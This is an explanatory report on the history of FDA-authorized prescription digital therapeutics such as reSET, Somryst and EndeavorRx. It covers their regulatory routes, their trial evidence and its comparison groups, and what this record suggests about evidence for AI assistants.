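# What the history of prescription digital therapeutics teaches about evidence for AI tools

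## What prescription digital therapeutics are and why AI tools are compared with them

A digital therapeutic is software that itself delivers a treatment for a disease or condition, sometimes together with hardware. A prescription digital therapeutic is one that a regulator has reviewed as a medical device and that patients can get only on a clinician's prescription. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Many of these products treat psychiatric or sleep disorders. Many also deliver an established treatment on a phone, most often cognitive behavioral therapy, which aims to change a patient's habits of thought and action.

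The field of prescription digital therapeutics is about ten years old, and companies in it have struggled. People who study AI assistants (products built on large language models that answer or act for a user) are now interested in its record. Makers of both have had to show that their software helps people, and the makers of digital therapeutics had to do so first.

### Where the category begins and ends

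*Pear Therapeutics' Failure*, a Stanford business school case (Tai, Goh and colleagues, 2023), traces the term "digital therapeutics" to a 2015 paper on an online diabetes prevention program. The standards body ISO issued a more formal definition in June 2023, and the industry's trade group, the Digital Therapeutics Alliance, adopted it the same month (*International Organization for Standardization (ISO) Digital Therapeutic Definition*, 2023). ISO defines a digital therapeutic as health software that treats or alleviates a disease, disorder, condition or injury by generating and delivering a medical intervention. The intervention must have a demonstrable positive effect on the patient's health, so an app without one doesn't qualify, even if it looks medical. The software may run on an ordinary phone, watch or headset, and it may be used alone or alongside drugs and talking therapy.

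The *Access to Prescription Digital Therapeutics Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, defines a prescription digital therapeutic by four conditions. The FDA must have cleared or approved the product, and its accepted use must be to prevent, manage or treat a medical condition. It must also work mainly through software and be a prescription device under federal rules.

Wellness apps differ from both in what their makers claim. Tai and colleagues explain that companies selling tools for tracking sleep or exercise don't claim a specific clinical benefit, and that a company that does claim one must provide clinical evidence. For example, a breathing exercise sold for relaxation is a wellness product, but Freespira, which teaches people with panic disorder to regulate their breathing, went through FDA review as a treatment.

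Diagnostic software provides information about an illness but does not treat it. The insurer Premera (2026) has separate policies for a diagnostic aid for autism and for prescription digital therapeutics. *Therapeutic Evaluation and Utilization Analysis of Mental Health Prescription Digital Therapeutics* (Xia, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), however, includes a jaw sensor that helps diagnose sleep apnea. It also describes Abilify MyCite, a pill with a sensor that records when the patient swallows it, as the first digital therapeutic, although its software tracks a treatment and does not deliver one. Any count of the field therefore depends on which products are included. Healthcare Brew's *New year, new digital therapeutics pilot* (2026) cites a review that found 192 FDA-cleared devices as of December 2024.

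Drug companies also provide companion apps, such as dose reminders and symptom trackers, with their medicines. The FDA (2026) set out separate rules for these apps in October and will treat most of what they display as promotional material.

### One product as a patient met it

Pear Therapeutics, a Boston company, made reSET for adults already in outpatient treatment for substance use disorder. The FDA's review summary, which Innolitics republishes online, describes the product in detail.

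According to Psychiatric News' *FDA Clears First Prescription-Based 'Digital Therapeutic'*, the physician prescribed 90 days of access in the form of a code, which the patient entered after downloading the app from the Apple or Google store. The app began with a user guide, followed by 61 therapy lessons. The 31 core lessons unlocked one at a time, each after the patient had passed the one before. The other 30, on subjects such as relationships, time management and living with hepatitis C, unlocked after those and could be taken in any order.

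Pear recommended four lessons a week, each taking 10 to 20 minutes. The lessons were mostly text, with some video and animation. In one, patients recalled the last time they used drugs and noted the circumstances; a sample screen in the FDA's file lists a friend, a party and a weekend evening. Most lessons ended with a quiz of four to ten questions. Questions answered wrongly came up again, and patients had to answer every question correctly three times to pass.

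Passing earned a spin of a virtual prize wheel, and a negative drug test also earned virtual rewards. A clinic could convert these into real rewards under its own rules. This is contingency management, in which clinicians directly reward abstinence and effort.

Every four days the app also showed patients questions about cravings and drug and alcohol use. The clinician could see the answers on a computer dashboard, next to a record of completed lessons, and could add urine test results and missed appointments. Patients kept going to the clinic throughout. Pear had to warn in the labeling that reSET was neither a stand-alone therapy nor a substitute for medication, and the Digital Therapeutics Alliance product page warns against using it to report an emergency.

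The app delivered only content written in advance. Patients moved at different speeds and chose different supplemental lessons, but the tenth core lesson was the same for everyone who reached it.

### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

The FDA reviews new kinds of device through its De Novo route and devices much like one already on the market through 510(k); "authorization" covers both. It authorized Pear's app reSET on September 14, 2017, followed by Pear's app for opioid use disorder, reSET-O, in December 2018 and its insomnia app, Somryst, in March 2020. In June 2020 the FDA authorized Akili's EndeavorRx, a video game for children with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Pear agreed in 2021 to go public in a deal worth about $1.6 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, and its assets sold for $6.05 million. Both figures are from the trade news service BioWorld. Akili turned to over-the-counter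 sales in 2023 and sold its assets in 2024. Rejoyn, an app for depression from the drug company Otsuka, was cleared in March 2024. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older Americans, began to cover some products in 2025. In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot program for prescribing products ahead of clearance. The FDA cleared Motivista, an app for schizophrenia, on July 30, 2026. It published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI on August 18, and the guidance on companion apps followed in October.

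### Five terms

Most arguments about evidence in this field depend on five terms. We can illustrate all five with a driving school that wants to know whether simulator lessons make drivers safer.

A **randomized trial** uses chance to assign people, or groups such as clinics, to a tool or a comparison. The school could toss a coin to decide whether each new pupil gets the simulator or the usual course. If pupils chose for themselves, the cautious ones might all pick the simulator, and the school would mistake the effect of their caution for an effect of the simulator.

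The **comparison group** is the people who do not get the tool being tested, here the pupils on the usual course. Nearly all new drivers improve with practice, so without a comparison group the school cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the simulator.

An **outcome** is a result that matters to the person, such as whether a new driver crashes in the first year.

A **process measure** describes how the service was given, such as whether the instructor covered every item on the lesson checklist. In medicine, it might be the quality of a doctor's notes.

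In AI, a **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to score and compare models. The driving school's written theory test is similar. It is cheap and the same for everyone, and pupils can take it without starting a car. Somebody still has to check separately whether pupils with high marks crash less.

The Motivista trial has most of these parts. Investigators randomly assigned 457 people with schizophrenia to Motivista or to a control app designed to take up a similar amount of attention each day. The main outcome was the change in negative symptoms over 16 weeks, measured in a clinical interview. Negative symptoms are the loss of motivation and pleasure that often comes with schizophrenia. Investigators also tracked whether participants did their daily tasks, which is closer to a process measure because a patient can do every task and feel no better.

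### The case for the comparison

AI assistants resemble digital therapeutics most in their economics. Both are software that somebody claims will help people, and each additional copy costs little. Tai and colleagues write that digital therapeutics appealed to investors because they offered the prospect of a branded drug's revenue without the development costs or the long wait. Both kinds of software also change after release. Pear and its rivals could revise a product in response to the data it collected, which no drug company can do with a pill. For Xia and colleagues, this makes it unclear how regulators can approve a product that keeps changing and that may, if it contains AI, "hallucinate" its responses.

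These features encourage makers to rely on indirect evidence. An outcome trial is slow and expensive, and the product may change before the results arrive. Measures of use or accuracy are available sooner and usually look better. In an early example, Otsuka promoted Abilify MyCite as a source of insight into whether patients take their medication but, as Xia and colleagues note, had no evidence that patients who used it took their pills more reliably or became healthier.

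Torous and Cipriani (2025), both psychiatrists, see a similar pattern in AI for mental health. In *A Paradigm Shift in Progress*, they draw on the disappointments of mental health apps and virtual reality. One much-noticed randomized trial of a therapy chatbot used a waitlist control, a comparison group that gets nothing from the study until it ends. They write that almost anything beats a waitlist, so such a trial can show that a treatment is feasible but not that it works. They also point to Microsoft's announcement that its models were four times as good as clinicians, in a test where the clinicians could not go online or consult a colleague. They add that AI companies have begun to propose their own benchmarks for success, such as OpenAI's HealthBench for health conversations.

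Prescription digital therapeutics and AI tools have also started to meet the same needs. A November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

### The case against it

reSET had 62 lessons for one diagnosis, delivered over 12 weeks, and a clinician decided who should use it. A trial could therefore take patients through nearly everything it could do. An AI assistant has no set list of lessons. The same person may ask it about chest pain and a tax form on the same day, and the answer can depend on how they word the question. No single trial could cover all of this, and it is not obvious which outcome investigators would choose to measure.

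Cleared devices and general-purpose assistants also differ in how they are updated. Xia and colleagues explain that a company with a cleared device must make a new 510(k) submission if it plans a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company behind a general-purpose assistant can replace the underlying model and keep the product's name. Earlier trials will then have tested a model that people no longer use.

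Chatbots also have no prescriber. With reSET, a clinician had matched the patient to the treatment and could watch for trouble on the dashboard. People turn to chatbots for emotional support on their own, often ones not designed for it. Torous and Cipriani found that as of August 2025 no chatbot's maker would accept medical or legal responsibility for treating a patient with a mental illness. One company with a model built for therapy told users in crisis that they were not allowed to use it.

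AI tools have far more users than prescription digital therapeutics. More than a billion people already use AI, while clinicians used Medicare's new billing codes for digital mental health treatment for only 446 patients through the third quarter of 2025, according to figures that the analytics company Komodo Health gave to Healthcare Brew. The Medicare figure covers one insurance program in one country, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but adjusting for that would not close the gap. Lessons about how to win over reluctant users will probably not apply to chatbots, which people have already adopted widely, even though most patients and clinicians did not take up mental health apps.

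A trial the size of Motivista's would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000, yet among a billion users that harm would affect 10,000 people. Makers of prescription digital therapeutics also had to produce evidence before they could sell their products, whereas AI assistants are already in use.

These are good reasons not to apply the rules for reSET to a chatbot. They are weaker reasons to ask for less evidence, because a product with open-ended content and no prescriber has fewer safeguards, so more depends on its makers' claims. The comparison fits best when an assistant does a therapeutic's job, as when someone with chronic insomnia asks it for help every night, and worst when someone wants a spreadsheet fixed. Most of the evidence comes from health care, and some of it won't apply elsewhere.

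This comparison raises the questions of what evidence should support an assistant once people are using it, and whether benchmark scores, which are quick and inexpensive to produce, can replace trials that measure what happens to its users.

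## How the FDA authorizes software treatments and what evidence it asks for

How much evidence the FDA wants for a prescription digital therapeutic depends partly on whether something similar is already on the market.

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, must go through premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. A device unlike anything already on sale also starts in class III, even if it is just software that delivers lessons on a phone. Its maker can use the De Novo process to ask the FDA to put it in class I or II. If the FDA agrees, makers of similar devices can use the 510(k) process and argue that theirs are equivalent to the first.

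Both routes start with what the maker says the product is for. A company that sells a general-purpose AI assistant without medical claims therefore usually doesn't have to submit anything to the FDA, whatever people ask the assistant.

### De Novo: how reSET got in

A maker can request De Novo classification after the FDA has turned down its 510(k) for lack of a suitable predicate, or directly if it finds no predicate itself. The federal regulation *De Novo Classification* (2021) requires the maker to describe its search for similar devices, name the probable risks to health and propose a safeguard against each. The maker must also summarize every study in the request, including any with negative or inconclusive results, and list the other published reports it knows of, favorable or not. If most of the data come from one investigator at one site, the maker has to explain why the results should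 hold elsewhere.

The FDA does not require a clinical trial for every device. In its guide for makers, *De Novo Classification Request*, it asks for clinical data "if applicable". The agency aims to decide on a request within 150 days, not counting time waiting for the maker to answer questions. It received Pear's request for reSET on May 16, 2016 and granted it 16 months later, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN160018*.

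To grant a request, the FDA must find that its rules for the device can give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. These rules include general controls, which apply across devices, and special controls, which the agency writes for one type of device. If the FDA declines the request, the maker cannot sell the device but can come back with more data. If it grants the request, it creates a regulation for the whole device type and publishes a summary of its reasons. Other companies can then use the device as a predicate.

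In its summary for reSET, on the Innolitics site, the FDA named three risks: the software might fail, people might use it wrongly, or the treatment might not work and the patient might get worse. A lesson on refusing drugs is unlikely to injure anyone, but a patient who relies on one that doesn't work may relapse.

The FDA made clinical data a special control for a new device type, the "computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders". Manufacturers must describe a validated model of therapy for the disorder and use clinical data to validate that model as the device delivers it. The rule does not set a minimum study size or require a randomized trial.

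Pear had a randomized trial of 507 people in which patients who used the program were more likely to be abstinent at the end of treatment than patients in standard care. But the patients in the trial used a desktop version, not the phone app Pear wanted to sell. A comparison showed that the two versions had equivalent content, and the FDA concluded that the app would probably bring a similar benefit. That inference was reasonable for a product with a fixed set of lessons, but it would be harder to justify for an open-ended AI assistant.

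The trial also limited Pear to two claims on the label, that reSET increases abstinence during treatment and that it keeps patients in their outpatient program longer. The label excludes people whose main drug is an opioid, who in the trial were less likely to be abstinent with the program than without it. Pear also had to disclose that nobody had studied whether reSET affected abstinence beyond 12 weeks or prevented later relapse. Only the program's users could earn prizes in the trial, so Pear had to add that nobody had evaluated reSET without such rewards.

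### 510(k): from substance use to insomnia

In a 510(k), the maker names a predicate and compares its device with it. FDA reviewers first check whether the two have the same intended use, then whether their technology differs. If it does, the differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness, and the data must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. If the device meets these requirements, the FDA declares it "substantially equivalent" and the maker can start selling it.

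Pear submitted its insomnia program, Somryst, on June 26, 2019, according to the FDA's database. It named as the predicate reSET, a program for drug and alcohol problems that is not obviously equivalent to one for sleep. A device's intended use is its general purpose, while its indications for use are the particular condition and patients it is for. In its summary of the submission, which appears in Innolitics' *K191716*, Pear gave both products the same intended use, computerized behavioral therapy for psychiatric disorders, so the difference in disorder was only a difference in indications.

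Pear also compared the products' features. Both delivered cognitive behavioral therapy through a phone app, using text, video and audio, and both gave clinicians a dashboard. reSET ran for 12 weeks and had quizzes and rewards, while Somryst ran for nine weeks and had a sleep diary. Pear argued that these differences reflected the needs of each product's patients and did not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA agreed and cleared Somryst on March 23, 2020.

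The FDA does not accept every change of indication. Under its guidance on general and specific uses, reviewers ask whether a difference in indications alters the intended therapeutic effect, and sleeping through the night is arguably a different effect from staying off cocaine. Pear's argument still had a good chance, because the FDA had written the 2017 regulation for reSET to cover "psychiatric disorders" rather than only "substance use disorder".

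The comparison with reSET could not show whether Somryst helped people sleep. But the special controls applied to the whole device type, so Pear also had to provide clinical data on insomnia. It submitted two randomized trials, one run by the University of Virginia with 303 adults and the other by the Australian National University with 1,149. In both, insomnia eased more with SHUTi, an earlier version of Somryst that ran in a web browser, than with a control website. As with reSET, nobody in the trials used the phone app that doctors would prescribe.

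Other companies soon used the same predicates. Lakhan (2025) found in *Decoding FDA Labeling of Prescription Digital Therapeutics* that Somryst became the predicate for SleepioRx, also for insomnia, DaylightRx, for generalized anxiety disorder, and MamaLift Plus, for postpartum depression. The makers of reSET-O and Rejoyn cited reSET. All seven products under the 2017 regulation therefore trace back to reSET. A good predicate can also shorten the review. The median review in Lakhan's sample took 271 days, but the FDA cleared the bowel-disorder app Parallel, whose predicate was an earlier web version of the same product, in 29 days.

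Lakhan, who works for the app maker Click Therapeutics, worries that companies will stay close to existing products instead of trying new ideas. Weak evidence at the start of a chain could also make later clearances easier. In 2025, the FDA cleared the attention game Prismira for adults with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with the children's game EndeavorRx as its predicate. Prismira users improved by 1.09 points on a computerized attention test, compared with 0.93 points reported for EndeavorRx. Albitar, Ulisse and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Mental Health*, point out that the 1.09-point improvement was below 1.4 points, the smallest change that counts as clinically important on that test.

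The wording of labels varies with the evidence and the maker's ambitions. In Lakhan's sample, 11 of 13 labels describe the product as a treatment, though most add a qualifier. Somryst, for example, "treats chronic insomnia by improving a patient's insomnia symptoms". Pear could claim only that reSET-O keeps patients with opioid use disorder in outpatient care. The maker of EndeavorRx could claim better attention on computer-based tests, but had to warn that behavior such as hyperactivity might not improve. Lakhan found one unqualified claim to treat a disease, for the migraine app CT-132, and suggests the wording may reflect greater confidence that the app works. But CT-132 is his employer's product, and he did not assess the quality of the trials.

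### How much evidence authorized products have

In *Mapping the evidence supporting FDA-authorized digital therapeutics, before and after authorization*, Amyx, Alebouyeh and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough count of this evidence so far. They went through 12,353 FDA documents and identified 45 digital therapeutics with a decision between 2019 and 2022. They then searched a trial registry, medical journals, the products' websites and the FDA's files for studies of each one. They found 436 studies, the earliest from 2001, with a median of seven per product and a maximum of 73.

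No studies were found for five products (11.1%). Twenty-one products (46.7%) had a pivotal randomized trial, the main trial of whether a product works for its first authorized use. Before authorization, 24 products (53.3%) had no public results, and only nine (20%) had public pivotal results. Fourteen products (31.1%) had the full range of studies, from early pilots to research on everyday use, including Somryst, whose studies began more than 13 years before its clearance.

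Amyx and colleagues found no pivotal trial for 65.6% of the products that first came through 510(k), compared with 23.1% of those that came through De Novo or premarket approval. A higher share for 510(k) products is expected, since a 510(k) can rely on a comparison with a predicate.

However, they found exactly the same percentages when they split the products by design. They found no pivotal trial for 65.6% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 23.1% of the others. In both splits, the percentages work out to 21 of 32 products and 3 of 13. The analysis doesn't separate the effects of route and hardware, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the 510(k) route.

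The 46.7% figure for pivotal trials covers all 45 products, so it should not be quoted as the share of prescription apps with such a trial. Of the 45, 32 (71.1%) combined software with hardware, only eight were software alone, and about a quarter did not require a prescription. The largest group was for muscle and joint problems, and none was for depression. Ten of the 13 products that were software alone, or software that connects to other devices, had a pivotal trial.

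Some of the missing studies may exist but be unpublished. Amyx and colleagues cite earlier research in which between 20% and 51% of the studies mentioned in FDA documents had never been published, so the FDA may have seen good data that doctors and patients have not. Still, the share of products without a pivotal trial showed no sign of falling over time. It was 52.4% for products first authorized before 2020 and 54.2% for those first authorized from 2020 to 2022.

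These results help explain why reviews disagree about what the FDA requires. Xia and colleagues write that prescription digital therapeutics must go through clinical trials, unlike most cleared devices. Albitar and colleagues write that 510(k) clearance does not necessarily require direct evidence of effectiveness. The special controls that began with reSET make Xia and colleagues' claim nearly right for behavioral therapy apps for psychiatric disorders, but it is too strong for digital therapeutics in general.

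### Two attempts to loosen the rules

The FDA has twice tried asking developers for less before a product reaches the market. In 2017 it started the Software Precertification Pilot Program, in which it planned to assess the company first. A developer with a good record of building and testing software could then get a lighter review of each product and would monitor how the product performed in use.

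MedTech Dive reported that Pear Therapeutics was one of nine companies in the pilot. According to Pear, Somryst was the first product the FDA reviewed in the pilot, but it also went through the ordinary 510(k) process, so its clearance doesn't show that the lighter review would have been enough. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that it could not put the approach into practice without new powers from Congress.

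In April 2020, during the pandemic, the FDA announced that it would not enforce the usual submission requirements for digital devices that treat psychiatric disorders, provided that they did not create an undue risk. A maker could market an app without a 510(k), and so without first showing the agency any clinical data. The FDA wanted to help people get mental health care while they were avoiding clinics.

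The policy was temporary, and the underlying law did not change. The federal public health emergency ended on May 11, 2023, and the policy expired on November 7, after a 180-day transition period. Makers that wanted to keep selling their products then had to go through the normal routes. The FDA had therefore not necessarily reviewed an app that was on the market during those years.

### Authorized products as of late 2026

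Lakhan counted 13 prescription products that consisted only of software as of May 2025, eight cleared through 510(k) and five authorized through De Novo. Albitar and colleagues, who searched FDA records on psychiatric products up to May 14, 2026, also list Prismira. The newest product is Motivista, tested as CT-155. Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*, reported its 510(k) clearance on October 7. It is for adults with schizophrenia who are also in outpatient care with a clinician.

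| Product | Condition | Route and year | Known predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| reSET | Substance use disorder | De Novo, 2017 | None |
| reSET-O | Opioid use disorder | 510(k), 2018 | reSET |
| Somryst | Chronic insomnia | 510(k), 2020 | reSET |
| EndeavorRx | Attention in children with ADHD | De Novo, 2020 | None |
| Parallel | Irritable bowel syndrome | 510(k), 2021 | Its own web version |
| Regulora | Pain from irritable bowel syndrome | 510(k), 2021 | |
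| Stanza | Fibromyalgia | De Novo, 2023 | None |
| AspyreRx | Type 2 diabetes | De Novo, 2023 | None |
| Rejoyn | Depression | 510(k), 2024 | reSET |
| MamaLift Plus | Postpartum depression | 510(k), 2024 | Somryst |
| SleepioRx | Chronic insomnia | 510(k), 2024 | Somryst |
| DaylightRx | Generalized anxiety disorder | 510(k), 2024 | Somryst |
| CT-132 | Prevention of migraine | De Novo, 2025 | None |
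| Prismira | Attention in adults with ADHD | 510(k), 2025 | EndeavorRx |
| Motivista | Negative symptoms of schizophrenia | 510(k), 2026 | |

Neither review would have included a new app for a physical illness after May 2025, so there may be a few more. Some psychiatric products also need extra hardware. Freespira measures the carbon dioxide in a patient's breath, NightWare runs on an Apple Watch and interrupts nightmares, and Prism uses sensors on the scalp to treat post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

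Authorized products are not always available. After Pear's bankruptcy, patients lost access to reSET and reSET-O, and the new owner, PursueCare, restored it only in August 2024.

### What authorization certifies

Albitar and colleagues advise clinicians to treat authorization as permission to market a product, not as evidence that it works. This is sensible for 510(k), where the FDA formally finds that a device is equivalent to another one. It slightly understates the evidence behind De Novo authorization, because the FDA must find reasonable assurance of effectiveness before it grants a request. For reSET, agency staff examined a randomized trial in detail and excluded a group of patients whom the program had not helped.

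Even so, a device with weak results can meet the De Novo standard. NightWare's maker had a trial of 65 veterans with PTSD and frequent nightmares, some of whom wore a sham device. Both groups improved, and the NightWare group improved more, but the difference was not statistically significant on any measure in the full sample. The FDA had already granted NightWare's De Novo request in 2020. The agency weighs probable benefit against probable risk, so when a device seems unlikely to hurt anyone, a small or uncertain benefit may be enough.

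Clearance also doesn't mean that a product meets other federal requirements. The FDA gave this warning about findings of equivalence in its letters to the makers of Somryst and DaylightRx. In the Somryst letter, it also pointed Pear to a misbranding rule that bars companies from using a clearance to suggest official approval. People often confuse clearance with approval. For example, pharmaphorum's *Click claims FDA okay for first-in-class schizophrenia DTx* (2026) describes Motivista's clearance as an FDA approval.

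Authorization means that the maker can legally sell the device for the use on its label and that the FDA has reviewed the case for that use. It does not show that a product works better than a drug or a therapist, that patients will finish the course, or that the benefit will last beyond the period studied. Doctors and insurers who want to know these things have to look at the trials.

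## What the trials of digital therapeutics measured, and against what comparison

The benefit a trial finds depends on what the comparison group received. In one trial of Sleepio, the insomnia program behind SleepioRx, investigators assigned 164 people to the program, to a placebo, or to their usual care alone. The placebo was a convincing but inactive imagery exercise. Albitar and colleagues report that 76% of the Sleepio group reached healthy sleep, meaning that they slept for more than 80% of their time in bed, compared with 29% of the placebo group and 18% of the usual-care group. Sleepio's advantage was therefore 58 percentage points over usual care and 47 points over the placebo.

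### What a comparison group rules out

People in trials often get better for reasons that have nothing to do with the treatment. Many sign up when their symptoms are at their worst, and symptoms tend to ease from there. Some expect an app to help, which can lift their mood or change how they fill in a questionnaire. Taking part also brings attention, through reminders and check-ins, and gives people something to do every day. Ideally, the comparison group gets all of this and lacks only the part of the treatment that investigators want to test.

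| Comparison group | What it accounts for | What can still inflate the result | Product tested this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | Recovery over time | Expectation, attention, and help that people put off while they wait | DaylightRx |
| Usual care | Recovery over time, ordinary treatment | Expectation, attention | reSET |
| Education material | Recovery over time, information, some expectation | Feedback, reminders, time spent on the program | Somryst |
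| Sham app | Recovery over time, attention, and expectation if the sham is convincing | Participants who guess which app they have | Rejoyn |

The trial of DaylightRx for generalized anxiety disorder compared people who used the program with people on a waitlist. After six weeks, 61% of the program group no longer met the threshold for the disorder, compared with 31% of the waitlist group. The 30-point difference combines the effects of the program, the expectation of getting better and the experience of being looked after, and this trial cannot separate them.

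Investigators can also compare a product with an active treatment, such as a drug or sessions with a therapist. Patients and insurers probably care most about this comparison, because it shows whether the product is as good as the alternatives. It is also the hardest comparison to do well in, and makers of digital therapeutics have rarely tried it. Albitar and colleagues note that the main trial of SleepioRx compared it with advice on sleep habits, not with in-person therapy or sleeping pills.

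Pear tried to fill this gap for Somryst with a network meta-analysis, a method that compares treatments indirectly through the comparison groups their trials have in common. The analysis ranked Somryst's parent program as the treatment most likely to be the best for insomnia, ahead of in-person therapy and drugs. But Pear paid for the analysis and employed three of its six authors, and the pooled trials had very different comparison groups, so the result is not a good substitute for a direct comparison, though it is a reason to run one.

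### reSET and Somryst

The trial behind reSET used usual care as its comparison. Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Internet-Delivered Treatment for Substance Abuse*, enrolled 507 people entering ten outpatient addiction programs. For 12 weeks, 252 of them had the usual treatment. The other 255 had the usual treatment with the software replacing about two hours of it a week, so extra hours of treatment probably don't explain the result.

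The main finding was that the odds of abstinence were 1.62 times as high in the software group as in the usual-care group (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.35). The odds are the chance that a patient is abstinent divided by the chance that the patient is not. If half of the usual-care patients were abstinent, for example, about 62% of the software group would be. Patients in the software group were also less likely to drop out of treatment.

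The benefit appeared mainly in people who were still using drugs or alcohol when they enrolled. Their odds ratio was 2.18, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.17 for those who were already abstinent. More than half of the participants were already abstinent, and the evidence that the software helped them is weak. The two confidence intervals overlap, however, so the trial doesn't prove that the software is useless to people who have already stopped.

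Patients' expectations are less of a problem here than in most trials that compare a treatment with usual care. Patients knew which group they were in, but investigators checked their reports against urine tests. In a later *Correction*, Campbell and colleagues said they had counted any drinking as a lapse, although the article said they counted only heavy drinking. This affected only 1.8% of the half-week periods they scored.

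The prizes are a bigger problem. Only patients in the software group could win them, partly by testing negative for drugs and alcohol, so the program rewarded the same result that the trial measured. Such rewards can reduce drug use by themselves. The trial is therefore evidence for the lessons and prizes together, not for the lessons alone.

Somryst's trial had a more demanding comparison. *Effect of a Web-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Insomnia Intervention* (Ritterband, Thorndike and colleagues, 2017) compared SHUTi, the web program that became Somryst, with an education website in 303 adults with chronic insomnia. The trial followed both groups for a year, unusually long for this field. The main outcomes were insomnia severity, time taken to fall asleep and time awake during the night. SHUTi users improved more on all three. A year later, 56.6% of them no longer had insomnia, according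 to a summary by the medical news site MDedge.

The 56.6% describes only the people who got SHUTi, some of whom would have recovered anyway, so it doesn't measure the program's effect. The evidence for the program is the comparison with the education group, which had less to do. In another trial of SHUTi, *Digital cognitive behaviour therapy for insomnia (dCBT‐I)*, the education site was a set of fixed pages that people could read whenever they liked, with no feedback or reminders to come back. SHUTi released a new lesson every week, set homework and adjusted its advice to each person's sleep diary. A trial like this shows that facts about sleep are not enough, but some of SHUTi's advantage may come from weekly contact with any structured program.

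SHUTi's trials, including a later one with 231 veterans, *Efficacy of an Internet-Delivered Intervention for Improving Insomnia Severity and Functioning*, also relied on people's own reports of their sleep. Self-reports are reasonable here because insomnia is largely a complaint about how one sleeps, but expectations can influence them more easily than they can influence a urine test.

Even so, the evidence for Somryst is among the best in the field. Two large trials had consistent results, the benefit lasted, and investigators measured the problem patients wanted to solve.

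### Sham apps for depression, schizophrenia and postpartum depression

A convincing sham app is hard to build because it has to look like a treatment and take as much time as one, but leave out whatever is supposed to work. Otsuka and Click Therapeutics used one to test Rejoyn, which combines short therapy lessons with a memory exercise using pictures of emotional faces. They enrolled 386 adults with major depression and measured symptoms on the MADRS, a standard depression scale.

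Depression scores fell by 9.03 points with Rejoyn and by 7.25 with the sham, so the sham group improved about 80% as much as the Rejoyn group. Without the sham group, the makers could have credited Rejoyn with all nine points, when it probably contributed closer to two.

Even those two points are uncertain. The makers' main analysis covered 354 of the 386 participants and found a difference of 1.78 points, with a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A supporting analysis of all 386 found a difference of 2.12 points, with a p-value of 0.021. These estimates are too close to be read as opposite results. But investigators name their main analysis in advance so that they can't pick the most flattering one later, and by that standard Rejoyn's trial failed, though the FDA still cleared the app.

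Comparing with a sham doesn't always shrink the effect this much. In a trial of MamaLift Plus with 141 women with postpartum depression, 86.3% of the treatment group had a clinically meaningful improvement, compared with 23.9% of the sham group. This is one of the largest effects in the field. But the trial was small and lasted only eight weeks, and every author worked for the maker and held shares or stock options in it, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

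In the schizophrenia trial described earlier, Motivista's makers also compared it, under the name CT-155, with a control app. The trial's main outcome was negative symptoms, which doctors now prescribe Motivista to treat, so a better score would show improvement in the illness itself.

### EndeavorRx: a better test score and an uncertain effect on symptoms

EndeavorRx did require such a guess. In the game, a child steers a character along a course while tapping certain targets as they appear and ignoring others. Akili designed it to train attention by making children do two things at once, at a difficulty that adjusts to each child.

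Kollins and colleagues tested EndeavorRx in *A novel digital intervention for actively reducing severity of paediatric ADHD (STARS-ADHD)* (2020). They enrolled 348 children aged 8 to 12 who had ADHD, took no medication for it and scored poorly on an attention test. For four weeks, 180 children played EndeavorRx and 168 played a word game, each for about 25 minutes a day, five days a week. Neither the families nor the investigators were supposed to know which game was the treatment.

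The main measure was the Test of Variables of Attention (TOVA). A child sits at a computer for about 20 minutes and responds to some signals but not others, while the software records slow, missed and mistaken responses. The average score rose by 0.93 points in the EndeavorRx group and by 0.03 in the word-game group, a statistically significant difference.

Investigators also rated the children's ADHD symptoms, which improved almost as much with the word game as with EndeavorRx. Total symptom scores fell by 5.7 points with the word game and 6.2 with EndeavorRx. Inattention scores fell by 3.2 and 3.6. These figures come from PMDA's *Review Report* (2025), the Japanese medical regulator's assessment of a local version of EndeavorRx.

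Dividing each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the children's scores varied, puts these results on the same scale. EndeavorRx's advantage was small on the attention test, at about 0.3 standard deviations, and close to zero on total symptoms, at about 0.06.

The most likely explanation is that the TOVA resembles the game. Both require a child to watch a screen and respond quickly to some signals but not others. Children who practice this for a month may get better at it and still forget their homework. The TOVA was a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of an outcome because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. In this trial, it improved while the outcome barely differed. When the FDA authorized the game, an outside researcher, Colder Carras, made a similar point to PsychiatryOnline and asked whether the game would change how children get on with family and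 friends.

Akili replied that the TOVA is objective. In *Testing a Digital Therapeutic for ADHD*, its researchers point to three randomized trials in which children who played a word game did not improve on the test. If a placebo doesn't raise TOVA scores, they argue, then a rise after EndeavorRx is probably real even without a comparison group. Akili relied on this reasoning in its later trials. In *Two single arm trials of AKL-T01, a digital therapeutic*, Stamatis, Farlow and colleagues (2024) gave EndeavorRx to 162 adolescents and 221 adults, without comparison groups, and reported better TOVA scores in both trials.

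This defense is fair for the TOVA result but doesn't work for symptoms, which improved a lot with the word game. In the adolescent trial, total symptom scores fell by 4.6 points, less than the 5.7-point drop among the younger children who played the word game in the first trial. The adolescents were older and had milder symptoms to begin with, so these figures don't show which game works better. But since symptom scores can fall this much without EndeavorRx, the 4.6-point drop is no evidence that it reduces symptoms.

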